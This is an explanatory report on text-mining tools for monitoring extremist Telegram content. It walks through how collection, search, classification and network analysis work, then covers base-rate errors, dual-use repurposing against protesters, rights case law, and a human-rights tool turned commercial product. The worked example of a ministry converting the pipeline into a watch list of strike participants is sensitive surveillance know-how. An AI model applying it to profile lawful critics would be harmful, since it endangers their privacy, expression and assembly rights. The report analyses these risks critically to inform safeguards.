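# Text-mining tools for monitoring extremist and armed-group social media: dual use, surveillance and safeguards

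## How the tools work and why they can be turned on ordinary users

Text-mining tools are programs that collect large amounts of text and sort, search or score it automatically. Academics and civil-society organisations (non-profit bodies independent of the state, such as human-rights and anti-racism groups) use them to study what extremists and armed groups publish online. Social media platforms use them to find posts that break their rules, companies sell them as a service, and police and intelligence agencies use them to look for threats. An armed group is an organised non-state force that takes part in an armed conflict. Extremist content is, roughly, material that promotes or justifies political violence or hatred, but governments and researchers define it very differently, and the definition they use determines whose posts the software picks out.

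Much of this work happens on Telegram, a messaging service where owners of public channels broadcast posts to subscribers. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) explains why groups under pressure like it. Channels reach subscribers directly rather than through networks of friends, and when a channel faces suspension, people can easily forward its content to private channels, where it remains available. The study extends this explanation to any actor whose content comes under institutional pressure, a description that fits a banned opposition newspaper as well as a jihadist group.

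### One post through the stages

Suppose a fictional armed group, the Northern Column, posts this on its public channel in a language few outsiders read: "The army burned the clinic at Serat. Our men answered last night. Those who can carry a rifle know where to find us." The claim about the clinic may be false, the boast about the night attack is propaganda, and the line about rifles is a recruitment appeal.

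The software first needs a list of places to collect posts from. *pytopicgram* (Gómez-Romero, Cantón Correa and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly shared program library for Telegram research. The user supplies a spreadsheet of channel names and a start and end date, and the program requests the messages through Telegram's API, the official interface that lets other programs request its data. Each message arrives with its time, view count and number of forwards. A short add-on also collects messages from channels that Telegram recommends alongside the listed ones, and repeats the process for as many rounds as the user sets, which researchers call snowball collection.

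Researchers can also collect data without the API. *A Multidisciplinary Approach to Telegram Data Analysis* (2024), a study of politically motivated hackers, scraped the channels' web pages, requesting each page as a browser would and extracting the text. Another source is leaked or seized data, which can include private messages. Researchers must also decide how much to keep. *TeleTwin* (2026), a project to simulate Telegram discussion during a crisis, kept every message from each chosen channel, including off-topic ones, to capture the channels' posting rhythm and forwarding habits as well as their statements on the crisis. A human-rights researcher who keeps every message from the Northern Column will still have a dated copy of the clinic claim if the group later deletes it.

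**Cleaning and translation.** The program strips out formatting and moves links, emojis and mentions of other accounts into separate columns. The links show where the group sends its readers. A translation model can then produce an English version, which lets a small team cover languages that none of its members speak. However, extremists often write in coded in-group language, the subject of *IYKYK* (2025), and a literal translation may lose the hidden meaning.

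**Search.** A keyword search for "Serat" returns every post that contains the word. In meaning-based search, a language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then ranks posts by how close their embeddings are to the query's. A search for "attack on a hospital" would find the Northern Column's post even though it contains neither "attack" nor "hospital". Researchers use this method to trace suspected misinformation back through its rewordings to the earliest version in the collection.

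**Classification.** A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to assign a text or an account to a category. People mark some hundreds or thousands of posts as "recruitment" or "not recruitment", and training adjusts the program until its answers resemble theirs. *A Multidisciplinary Approach to Telegram Data Analysis* used TF-IDF, an older and more transparent way of turning words into numbers. A common version multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a post by log(N/n), where N is the number of posts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. "Rifle" therefore gets a high weight in a post if few other posts use it, while "the" gets almost none because nearly every post contains it. A neural network combines the weights into a single value z, and its last unit converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A recruitment score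 of 0.91 for the Northern Column's post would mean that the program rates it as similar to the posts people marked as recruitment. The user chooses the score above which a post counts as a hit. Tests of how often such hits are wrong give mixed results. A researcher can use the hits to count likely recruitment appeals per week.

**Topic and network analysis.** Topic modelling groups similar posts without needing labelled examples. Gómez-Romero and colleagues concede that it may be less precise than a trained classifier but say it is easier to apply to new material. It might show that a third of the Northern Column's output concerns attacks on medical sites. Network analysis traces connections. On Telegram, a forwarded message carries the name of the channel it came from, so the program can map the chain of channels that passed on the clinic story. The *TeleTwin* researchers also used forwards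 to enlarge their collection, adding the 50 channels outside their initial selection that others forwarded most, whatever the topic.

At the end, the user sees a dashboard of charts and may also set an alert, such as an email when more than ten recruitment posts a day mention Serat. An aid organisation with staff near Serat would have good reason to want that alert.

### The same software with different inputs

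An analyst in an interior ministry could turn the same software on ordinary users without changing any of the code. The analyst would replace the channel file with one that lists a student union, a bus drivers' strike committee and a regional news site, and change the keywords to "bridge", "Friday" and "march". Officials would relabel the training examples so that the classifier separates "call to disorder" from everything else.

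Suppose a strike committee posts, "The ministry lied about our wages. Bring your neighbours to the bridge on Friday." Snowball collection adds a tenants' association because Telegram recommends its channel next to the committee's. The tools translate posts in a minority language, and meaning-based search finds people who write "the usual place" instead of "the bridge". The classifier scores the committee's post 0.91 because it closely resembles posts that officials marked. Network analysis identifies the channels that spread the call fastest. The analyst receives an alert on Thursday evening and needs only one more operation on the same data to produce a watch list of the people who promised to come.

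Researchers already describe these tools as useful for studying both extremism and ordinary politics. Gómez-Romero and colleagues say their library can help to monitor disinformation and extremist rhetoric, and to study political movements and grassroots initiatives. *Israel-Hamas war through Telegram, Reddit and Twitter* (2025) describes an archive of 317 million Telegram messages from 2.2 million users as a rich source for research on disinformation, scams and political protests. Neither work reports any misuse, and studying protest is ordinary social science. But an archive that is useful for studying one of these subjects is useful for the others, and the software works the same way whatever the purpose of the person running it.

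### From posts to people

Content-level analysis produces results about posts, themes or channels, for example that the clinic story spread through fourteen channels or that recruitment appeals doubled in March. Person-level analysis attaches a score, profile or flag to an individual or an account. The further operation that turns the first into the second usually happens during network analysis, when the program groups its results by account instead of by channel or topic. The technical change can be as small as naming a different column. If one user wrote eight comments that each scored above 0.8, the program now counts eight hits for that user and places them in a ranking.

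A program can group posts by account only if the collection stage stored account identifiers. Posts in a broadcast channel normally carry the channel's name, while comments and group chat messages carry the writer's. *TeleTwin* uses only public broadcast channels, so it holds much less data about individuals than a project that also collects comments. The line between monitoring content and monitoring people isn't always clear, though. Some classifiers take whole accounts as input, so even their first score is about a person, and flagging a channel that one blogger runs in practice flags the blogger.

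Person-level analysis can be legitimate, as when a war-crimes investigator needs to know who ordered the burning of a clinic. But an account's score measures only similarity in writing, and Scrivens, Freilich and colleagues point out in *Data Collection in Online Terrorism and Extremism Research* that most researchers who rely on public posts have no independent record of which users were violent offline.

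An account or a picture can quickly lead to a name and address. The European Court of Human Rights described one instance in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist who was facing prison for peaceful protests. The anti-extremism unit of the underground police found photographs of the journey during "monitoring of the Internet" and took screenshots from a public Telegram channel. By 26 August the unit had his name and home address, and on 30 August police arrested him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. The police allegedly identified him by facial recognition, so this is not a text-mining case, but the unit started with the kind of material that text-mining tools collect.

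The Norwegian Board of Technology recommended that police begin with aggregate data and identify individuals only within specific investigations, according to Brown and Cowls (2015) in *Check the Web*, a report for the EU-funded research network VOX-Pol. A police officer they interviewed broadly agreed, but wanted more weight given to the intent of the person posting, because someone who seeks the largest possible audience is in a different position from someone whom an officer follows down a street. That argument is fair when applied to the Northern Column's spokesman, but weaker for a person who left one comment under the strike committee's post.

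### Dual use and function creep

A dual-use tool can serve both a protective purpose and a harmful one. The European Union's definition covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications, which does not fit a ministry that monitors a workers' strike. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) propose defining dual use in language technology as the malicious reuse of technical and research products that people developed without harmful intent. They also surveyed professionals in the field and received 48 complete responses. Surveillance was the only harm that respondents named for text mining and information retrieval, while for machine translation they also named crime. Respondents nevertheless rated text mining the least vulnerable to misuse of the eleven areas reported, at 2.7 out of 5. Some of these averages may rest on as few as three answers,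 so the ranking is weak evidence.

Kaffee and colleagues centre their definition on "violence" and exclude "sanction", by which they mean violence that those in power perceive as justified, such as a government's penalties for breaking its rules. Read literally, that would leave out a state that fines a protester under its own law, a case the broader definition covers.

Function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond its original one, can happen without malice. *Digital identity architectures* (2023) gives one reason it is hard to stop, which is that little constrains what the holder of data does with it after collection. Brown and Cowls add that a monitoring system is expensive to build but cheap to run again, so an agency that bought one to deal with serious harms can use it against minor ones at little extra cost. The ministry in the example might have acquired its software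 to follow the Northern Column and started using it on the bus drivers two years later.

Whether that counts as function creep is debatable. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity. Each extension looks minor, but a critic who uses the term is claiming that the system has become a different kind of thing. The ministry could answer that it was always responsible for public order and that a strike on a bridge is a matter of public order. Much then depends on how precisely the original purpose was written down.

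### Who counts as an extremist

Changing the labels was the easiest of the ministry's three substitutions because "extremist" has no agreed meaning. *IYKYK* notes that the long academic dispute over the term makes labelling difficult and can bias data sets. The paper uses "extremism" for ideologies that promote violence against an out-group, but follows earlier work in using "radical content" for material that expresses a radical perspective in opposition to a political, social or religious system. The strike committee's post is plainly not extremist by this definition, but a strict official could classify it as radical content.

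Brown and Cowls find reasonable consensus among states that inciting, recruiting for and training for terrorism should be crimes, even without an agreed definition of terrorism. Disagreement begins with material that does not encourage violence. A police officer told Brown and Cowls that everyone has a sense of what extremist material is but struggles to define it, and that colleagues debated how far they were acting as "the thought police".

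Belarus shows how broadly a state can apply the label "extremist". Human Constanta (2025), a Belarusian human-rights organisation, counted 8,383 items on the state's list of "extremist materials" in July 2025, including 2,300 Telegram channels. With trivial reformatting, those channel entries could be fed into a collection program as its list of channels to collect. A separate list of "extremist formations" had 353 entries by 16 April 2026, according to the European Union Agency for Asylum in *Anti-extremism and anti-terrorism laws*. Most were civil-society organisations and initiatives; in March the security service had added the Belarusian Helsinki Committee, which has worked on human rights there since 1995. By December 2025, around 2,800 people had faced criminal prosecution for posts, comments and messages, according to the asylum agency's *Use of the legal system against government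 critics*. Police arrested Hanna Kandratsenka in May 2022 over what ARTICLE 19 (2025), a free-expression organisation, describes as a handful of critical comments in Telegram channels.

Vague labels cause problems in democracies too. Police kept the name and personal details of John Catt, a peace campaigner with no convictions, in what they called the "Extremism Database". In *Case of Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to privacy. Jusletter IT reports that the Court was concerned that the rules did not clearly define "domestic extremism".

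### Why public posts still raise questions of rights

Both of the imagined analysts could say that they read only what anyone can read. The argument has some force, since people who post in public channels usually want an audience, but that doesn't mean they expect the audience to track them. A legal expert told Brown and Cowls that an officer who acts on a hunch and checks someone's Twitter feed several times every day goes too far, whereas looking once at the last two weeks of posts is much less of a problem. An automated tool repeatedly collects and stores posts by default, which turns scattered remarks into a file.

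European human-rights law on privacy follows similar reasoning. In *Glukhin*, the European Court of Human Rights restated that authorities interfere with private life when they collect and store data on particular individuals, even if the data concern only public activities. A state can justify an interference that is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Russia failed to do so, and the court also found a violation of freedom of expression, because Glukhin's demonstration was peaceful and the authorities' only objection was that he had not notified them of it. The tools put freedom of expression at risk more widely when their category labels cover lawful criticism, since critics may then face punishment or decide to keep quiet.

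Network analysis affects freedom of association because it records who is connected to whom. On the related right of peaceful assembly, the United Nations Human Rights Committee says in its General Comment No. 37 that monitoring social media for information about who takes part in peaceful assemblies may infringe participants' privacy, even when the assembly is held in public. The committee applies its standards on information gathering to "public or private entities", so they cover a non-profit research team as well as a ministry. A map of the Northern Column's audience would include many people who have done nothing wrong. A police officer told Brown and Cowls that chasing every follower of a terrorist group could waste police time, since the followers may include reporters, undercover police and "sad 16 year olds".

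## What accuracy tests show, and what they do not

Researchers hold back part of the labelled data during training, then run the finished classifier on that data and compare its answers with the labels. This test measures how often posts with scores like the Northern Column's 0.91 for recruitment turn out to be something else, which the score itself does not show.

Researchers report a classifier's test results in a few standard numbers. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category. Many papers combine precision P and recall R into one F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. All of these numbers measure agreement with labels that people chose, so a classifier can score well by reproducing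 its labellers' mistakes.

### Tools that sort posts

Ceasefire Iraq is a website where civilians and local organisations report abuses, and analysts at Minority Rights Group, a human-rights organisation, have used it since 2016. The site also included a content-level classifier that searched Arabic Twitter for mentions of abuse. In *An NLP-Powered Human Rights Monitoring Platform*, Alhelbawy, Lattimer and colleagues (2020) describe how they built the classifier. Five annotators sorted each of 20,151 tweets about violence into one of eight classes, such as crime, accident, conflict and human rights abuse. The researchers dropped tweets on which the annotators agreed too little. Of the 16,292 tweets left, 11.5% were classed as human rights abuse. The researchers trained several programs on 70% of the remaining tweets and tested the programs on the other 30%.

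The program with the best F1 score, a neural network that reads words in order, had 82.5% precision and 69.2% recall. A much simpler program found 94.3% of the abuse tweets, but three-quarters of its flags were wrong. Alhelbawy and colleagues wanted few false alarms and judged a precision of about 85% good enough for live use.

Abuse was more common and clearer in the test than it would be on Twitter at large, because the researchers had collected the tweets with a list of violence-related keywords and then removed the ambiguous ones. In one respect, though, the test was harder than real life, because nearly all the non-abuse tweets were also about violence. A program that divided the tweets into two groups without labels put about 94% of both kinds in the same group. Mistakes did little harm in either setting. The platform stored only the tweets' identification numbers and no personal information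 about their writers, so a false alarm meant that an analyst read an irrelevant tweet.

*Decoding Hate* (Alrhmoun, Maher and Winter, 2020) used hand-made rules to sort 6,290 pieces of Islamic State propaganda by theme, to help platforms decide what to review first, for example executions before photographs of markets. Its content-level program used only the titles. The researchers linked the 803 most frequent title words to 22 themes and made 232 words decisive, so a title containing "markets" was always classed as commercial life. The program assigned a single theme to 4,848 items, or 77% (reported as 79%), and agreed with the human coders 91% of the time. It couldn't classify "the production of fishing boats" because "fishing" was linked to agriculture and "production" to industry. The 91% agreement is respectable, given that three Arabic-speaking experts initially disagreed about 14% of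 a sample.

However, every item in the archive was already known to be propaganda, so the study doesn't test whether the program could tell an Islamic State photo report on a market from a local newspaper's. It does show that content-level analysis can track changes in a group's propaganda. Material about civilian life fell from about 49% of the sorted items in 2015 to 7% in 2019, as the group lost territory. A few misfiled titles wouldn't change that overall trend.

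Nemkova, Ubani and colleagues (2023) tested more ordinary material in *Detecting Human Rights Violations on Social Media during Russia-Ukraine War*. They collected 2.3 million posts from 95 public Telegram channels, drew a random sample from each channel and split the sample into 15,693 sentences. Native Russian speakers with differing political views marked sentences that mentioned the killing of civilians, the destruction of civilian buildings, rape, torture, execution or the mistreatment of prisoners. Only 273 sentences, under 2% of the total, qualified.

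With so few examples, the researchers' classifier, a version of the multilingual language model mBERT, at first found only 31% of the violations in the test set. They then used software to translate the positive training sentences through other languages and back, for instance from Russian to Arabic to Japanese to Russian. This produced 1,140 paraphrases for training. Recall rose to 82%, with a precision of 47%. For comparison, a list of 30 keywords that included "tortures", "civilians" and "city" had a precision of 12%.

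The test set contained 3,139 sentences and just 45 violations. The classifier therefore flagged about 79 sentences, 37 of them correctly. With so few true cases, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. The published recall may also be somewhat too high, because a second annotator checked only the posts that the first annotator or an early version of the classifier had flagged, plus a random sample of the others. A violation missed by both the first annotator and the early classifier therefore usually stayed in the data as a non-violation.

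### Tests of large language models

Organisations no longer have to train a classifier, because they can describe the category to a large language model and ask whether a post fits it. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models this way on 1,000 posts from the earlier Telegram project, half of which mentioned violations. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini Flash 2.0 wrongly flagged 5 to 8% of the posts that mentioned no violations and missed 28 to 35% of those that did. GPT-4.1-mini raised fewer false alarms (4%) but missed more violations (45%).

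The researchers also changed the language of the instructions but not the posts. The four larger models gave fairly steady results. The F1 scores of two small models that anyone can download and run without usage fees, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, varied by 0.35 to 0.40, and with instructions in Lingala or Burmese these models wrongly flagged more than 80% of the harmless posts. This is a problem for small charities, which have the most reason to choose a free model. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones probably do better. An organisation that works in Burmese would still be unwise to rely on a score obtained with English instructions.

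*IYKYK* tested seven language models on the slang of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and of Incels, a misogynist one. When asked whether a given word was in-group language, the best model reached an F1 score of 64.4% for Stormfront and 80.0% for Incels. Seeing words in use helped the model that wrote the definitions, which got 44.7% of Incels terms right with only a general description of the task and 90.3% with ten example posts. In one serious mistake, it defined "roping", which means suicide on the Incels forum, as forming romantic relationships.

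In the yes-or-no task, example posts made most models more likely to label a word as in-group language, which raised recall but lowered precision. The researchers suspect the cause was the statement that the posts came from the forum in question. If so, a model told that a post comes from a suspect channel may mislabel ordinary words as code.

The study also tested programs that grade a text on a six-step scale from neutral to calls for action against others. After extra training on forum posts, the best program reached an average F1 of 62.1% across the six steps. Recognising that a text is about extremism is evidently easier than judging how extreme its writer is, and the second task is what matters for analysing individuals.

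### Tools that score people

*Unifying the Extremes* (Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2025) builds a person-level measure from psychological questionnaires. The researchers took 89 statements from existing scales of authoritarianism, nationalism, readiness for violence and similar traits, and calculated how close each post's embedding was to each statement's. They then used factor analysis, which groups items that rise and fall together, to reduce the 89 results to 11 traits they call the "Extremist Eleven". Averaging the scores across a user's posts gives that user's profile.

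To test whether the profiles could predict who would join incel communities on Reddit, the researchers compared earlier posts by 82 people who later became regulars there with posts by 100 randomly chosen users. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen future member scores higher than a randomly chosen user from the comparison group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The profiles reached a little over 0.6 up to ten months before a person joined and about 0.9 three to four months before.

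An AUC of 0.9 doesn't give the error rate at any particular cut-off. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary users would catch only about 30% of future members. The comparison also favoured the method. Future members made up 45% of the sample, far above their share of Reddit users, and the two groups' posts came partly from different years, so some of the difference may reflect changing topics. The study predicts who joins a forum, where most activity is talk.

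Lahnala and colleagues give an example of a false alarm. A member of a women's forum wrote that if she ever worked with people, she would treat "below-average people like me even better". The program gave the post a high score for being cold and calculating because its wording resembled a questionnaire item. The researchers had tried methods that detect whether a writer agrees with a statement, but they chose to compare wording instead, partly because that needs less computing. They list false positives and stigma among the risks of using their model for early detection.

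In *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025), who work for the British defence company QinetiQ, go further and propose tracking individuals over time. The paper carries a copyright date of 2020–2021. They tested a classifier on 839 quotations from 48 people on Wikiquote, a public collection of quotations, using politicians to represent the general population. Three raters from the same team labelled 681 quotes centrist, 130 extremist and 28 terrorist. When separating terrorist quotes from all others, the classifier correctly labelled 97% of the terrorist quotes and 95% of the rest. When separating all three groups, it correctly labelled only 47% of the extremist quotes and mislabelled 43% of them as terrorist.

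Twenty-eight quotes is a very small sample. Even in this data set, the classifier wrongly flagged about 41 of the other 811 quotes (5%) and correctly flagged 27, so about 60% of the quotes it flagged as terrorist were not. Lane and colleagues also describe dividing the data by quote and don't mention keeping each speaker's quotes together, so the program may have trained on some of Osama bin Laden's statements and then recognised his style in others.

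The tracking stage treats each statement as a noisy measurement of the speaker's "state of mind". It reduces the statement's embedding to a point on a two-dimensional map and feeds the points into a Kalman filter, a method engineers developed for tracking moving objects with sensors. In the filter's model, the state x keeps drifting in roughly the same direction: x(t + ΔT) = Fx(t) + w. Here F moves the point forward by its speed times the elapsed time ΔT, and w is random variation. An analyst would receive an alert when the estimated probability of involvement in terrorism passed a threshold.

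The paper's starting assumptions affect its results more than the filter does. It takes the share of each kind of person from its data set, in which five of the 48 people (10.4%) are terrorists. It sets the chance of making a terrorist statement at zero for centrists, because none in the data made one, and at 24.8% for terrorists. By Bayes' rule, someone who makes one terrorist statement is then about 98% likely to be a terrorist. If instead one person in 10,000 were a terrorist and the classifier misread 5% of ordinary statements, as it did in the test, someone with one flagged statement would have about a 0.06% chance of being a terrorist.

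### Why most flags can be wrong

That drop from 98% to 0.06% is caused by the base rate, the share of a population that really belongs to the category. The published tests also show its effect. The specificity figures below are calculated from the published results, as are the precision figures for the language models and for Lane and colleagues.

| Test | True cases in the test data | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
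|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alhelbawy and colleagues, tweets | 11.5% | 69% | 98.1% | 82.5% |
| Nemkova and colleagues (2023), sentences | 1.4% | 82% | 98.6% | 47% |
| Nemkova and colleagues (2025), posts, three best-balanced models | 50% | 65–72% | 92–95% | 89–94% |
| Lane and colleagues, quotes | 3.3% | 97% | 95% | 40% |

The 2023 Telegram classifier has higher recall and specificity than the Ceasefire classifier, but its flags are far less reliable because true cases were an eighth as common in its test data. The language models have the highest precision in the table because half of their test set consisted of violations. In the 2023 random sample, 25 of the 610 test posts (about 4%) contained a violation. At that share, with the same error rates, the models' precision would fall to between 26% and 38%.

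Monitoring a whole population is much harder. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would be better overall than any in the table. If a researcher ran it on 1,000 hand-picked posts, 200 of them true recruitment appeals, it would flag 180 of the 200 and 8 of the other 800, so its precision would be 180/188, or about 96%.

Now the interior ministry runs the same classifier on 10 million accounts, of which 1,000, or one in 10,000, belong to real recruiters. It flags 900 of these and 1% of the other 9,999,000 accounts, which is 99,990. The precision is 900/100,890, or about 0.9%, so more than 99 of every 100 flagged accounts do not belong to recruiters, even though the classifier's error rates are the same as before.

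The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, but low rates are realistic. *Beyond the pale* (2026) found about one extremist document in 2,000 in a sample of text used to train language models. This estimate is a lower bound, and it is rough because the sample contained so few cases. At one in 2,000, the same classifier would have a precision of about 4%.

A better classifier would help, but its specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.991% for half of the ministry's flags to be right. That would be hard to demonstrate. Even if the classifier made no mistakes in a test, the test would need over 30,000 reliably labelled non-cases to give reasonable confidence in such a low error rate, and Lane and colleagues had 811.

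Errors also accumulate when a tool is used to flag people rather than individual posts. Suppose a program wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts and puts an account on a list after one flagged post. If its errors were independent, a harmless user who wrote 100 posts would have a 63% chance of being listed. Requiring several flagged posts reduces the problem, but it helps less for someone who often writes about war or religion, because their posts tend to trigger the same error repeatedly.

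A security agency may start with a lead, such as a channel that a known recruiter runs, and scan only the people around it rather than a whole population. This can make precision much higher. If 50 of a channel's 1,000 commenters are recruiters, the example classifier flags 45 of them and about 10 other people, a precision of over 80%. But the assumed specificity of 99% is less likely to hold there, because people who comment in the same channel share topics and slang, and the Ceasefire and QinetiQ tests both suggest that classifiers have difficulty separating neighbouring groups. The case for targeted scanning also doesn't justify the broad watch lists that easy data collection makes tempting.

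### Counting without naming

A researcher often doesn't need to know which posts are recruitment appeals, only how many there are. For that purpose a classifier's errors are partly correctable. Let p be the true share of cases. The share flagged combines correct flags and false alarms:

share flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

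Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. In the hand-picked set, the classifier flagged 188 of 1,000 posts, or 18.8%. The formula gives (0.188 + 0.99 − 1)/0.89 = 0.20, which is the true share. The correction doesn't identify which 8 of the 188 flags are wrong, but someone counting appeals per month doesn't need that information.

The correction depends on knowing the error rates, and when true cases are rare, a small mistake in those rates can make the estimate badly wrong. The ministry's scan flagged 1.0089% of accounts. With the true specificity of 99%, the formula gives the correct figure of one in 10,000. If the ministry believes the specificity is 99.1%, the formula gives 0.122%, about twelve times the true figure, and officials would announce some 12,200 recruiters in a country that has 1,000. If it believes the specificity is 98.9%, the estimate is negative.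 In the hand-picked set, the same error from 99% to 99.1% would move the estimate only from 20% to 20.1%.

Nobody is likely to know a classifier's specificity to a tenth of a percentage point, especially for new material. An error that small matters little where the category is common, so estimates of content, such as the themes of Islamic State propaganda, are fairly safe. Headlines about the number of extremists in a general population deserve much more suspicion, because extremists are rare and even a small error can greatly distort the count.

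### Dialect, religion and quotation

Error rates also differ between groups of users, which an average can hide. Alhelbawy and colleagues found that most of the tweets their simpler programs misclassified were in dialect. Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic in news and official writing, and regional dialects in everyday life, including much of what they post online. The software the researchers used to split words into stems and endings suited the standard language, and its output didn't improve the results.

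Zaghouani (2026), in *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, a review of twenty years of work on Arabic language software, lists the handling of dialect among the field's main failures. For about a decade, researchers assumed that tools built for standard Arabic would need only modest adaptation. In his experience, even models with additional training on dialect keep failing on Gulf, Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic, because these dialects use constructions that the standard language lacks. He gives no error rates, and the Ceasefire team didn't publish separate scores for dialect either, so the tools seem to do worse on dialect, but it isn't clear by how much.

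Labels also vary. Zaghouani's team found that Arabic speakers from different countries and with different politics often disagreed about whether a statement was offensive. Developers usually take a majority vote and train the classifier on the result. If 40% of speakers find a remark offensive and 60% don't, the data set records it as not offensive, and later accuracy scores don't reflect the disagreement. A ministry that hires all its labellers from one side of a conflict could get an excellent score for a classifier that reproduces that side's view.

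Classifiers may wrongly flag Muslim users by treating religious language as a sign of extremism. Lane and colleagues found that references to religious terms were among the words most typical of their extremist category. To guard against this problem, they included Islamic anti-violence campaigners in the data, so that the program would have examples of people who write about Islam without supporting violence. But they report no separate error rate for the campaigners, so the test doesn't show whether this worked. Lahnala and colleagues drew their jihadist material from religious and ideological quotations in two Islamic State magazines and compared it with English-language Reddit posts. They had no matching set of ordinary Muslim religious writing, so it is hard to tell how much the resulting traits measure extremism and how much they measure religious style.

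News reports and general discussion cause false alarms. In the 2023 Telegram test, the most common were sentences about death or violence that didn't describe a violation. One listed constitutional reform, judicial independence, torture and domestic violence as topics covered in a publication. The classifier had learned to associate "torture" with violations and did not distinguish a list of contents from an account of an event.

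Quotation, irony and counter-speech (posts that argue against extremist claims) probably cause similar errors. A reporter who quotes the Northern Column's appeal, a cleric who repeats it to condemn it and a teenager who mocks it all use most of the same words. A program that scores similarity, as the Extremist Eleven method does, therefore has little basis for telling them apart. The published scores do not separate such posts from the rest, so they do not show how often these tools flag critics of an extremist group as supporters. *IYKYK* includes an example of how hard non-literal language can be. On one of the forums, "apache" refers to a transphobic joke, but all ten example posts that the model received were about actual helicopters, which misled it.

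### What human review can catch

Developers commonly answer that a person checks a classifier's output before anyone acts on it. This reply is convincing for content-level work. Nemkova and colleagues designed their 2023 system to send flagged posts to an analyst, who in their test would have read about 79 sentences instead of 3,139. More than half of those 79 would have been irrelevant, but this would hardly have mattered with so few to read.

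The ministry's reviewers would have 100,890 accounts to check. At ten minutes each, that is about 16,800 hours, or roughly a year's full-time work for ten people. If the ministry repeated the scan monthly and each scan produced as many new flags, it would need about 120 reviewers. One in every 112 accounts they checked would belong to a real recruiter, and they would never see the 100 recruiters the classifier missed.

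Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they recognise 90% of the real recruiters who reach them and correctly clear 95% of everyone else, and their errors are independent of the classifier's. They would confirm 810 recruiters and about 5,000 other people, so 86% of the confirmed list would still be wrong. If they cleared 99% of the others, the list would still include about 1,000 innocent people alongside the 810 recruiters. Real reviewers would probably do worse than this, since a post that a program misclassifies, such as a sarcastic one in an unfamiliar dialect, can easily mislead a tired official as well.

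The quality of human judgement depends on what the person can see. *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (2024) reports that its automatic detector, which judges accounts by their messages, outperformed human moderators by 11.6%. Those moderators were channel owners who had little information about the accounts, and the study leaves open whether the detector would work on other propaganda campaigns. Still, the result suggests that adding a human reviewer does not guarantee a better decision. Reviewers with more time and context would do better, but that context includes a person's older posts, contacts and perhaps identity. The ministry would therefore have to look into each of the 99,990 people whom the classifier flagged by mistake before it could clear them.

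## Research tools that passed to security customers

The interior ministry in these examples runs software that someone else wrote for another purpose. Extremist Explorer is a real tool that changed hands, and public sources clearly document the change. A human-rights organisation built it to study violent extremists in the United States, and an American company now sells a much-altered successor to corporate security departments.

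### A human-rights tool becomes a company

Human Rights First is an American advocacy organisation that mostly provides legal help to refugees. Welton Chang, its first chief technology officer, founded the Innovation Lab that developed Extremist Explorer. According to *Extremist Explorer*, the organisation's web page for prospective users, the program collected data from social media sites, forums and chatrooms and automatically picked out violent hate speech. It also included a database, facial recognition and SpiderFoot, a program that gathers public information about items such as usernames and email addresses. Researchers and journalists who specialised in extremism could apply for access by email.

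The tool could therefore analyse individuals while it still belonged to a human-rights group. A user with a photograph of someone at a rally might have been able to use the face to find a name, which is roughly what the Moscow police allegedly did with Nikolay Glukhin. Human Rights First's control over who could use the tool was the main protection for ordinary people.

That arrangement ended when Human Rights First turned the project into a company, Pyrra Technologies, with Chang as chief executive. The organisation explained in a press release, *New enterprise uses machine learning to detect extremism across online platforms* (7 December 2021), that it wanted to raise enough investment to expand the tool quickly. Kristofer Goldsmith, who advised Human Rights First on extremism, said that researchers could no longer watch all the relevant platforms at once.

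The financial argument is plausible. Human Rights First's *Audited Financial Statements* (2022) put the cost of the whole Innovation Lab at $842,667 in 2021, about 6% of the organisation's spending excluding donated legal work. Grants earmarked for the lab covered nearly all of that cost. Pyrra started with $1.3 million, according to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation that interviewed Chang in 2022. By then the company was scanning about 100 million messages a week from more than 20 sites, which would be difficult for a charity that depends on grants.

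In the press release, Human Rights First named human-rights defenders, journalists and pro-democracy organisations as users who could benefit. The Center on Extremism at the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, was an early user. The release did not mention corporate or government customers, although a venture-backed company needs customers who can pay.

### Pyrra's customers

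Pyrra soon had a price list, with fees ranging from $110 a month for an individual to $5,000 a year for a business, according to a 2022 report by InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups. Buyers no longer had to be researchers or journalists, though Pyrra may still have checked who they were.

Authentic8's *What we can find when we know where to look*, a blog post by a firm that sells software to online investigators, describes how Pyrra alerted government agencies, police and companies to possible attacks. Clients could also follow mentions of a company, a place or a named person, such as the company's chief executive, and the software picked out those that looked violent or extreme.

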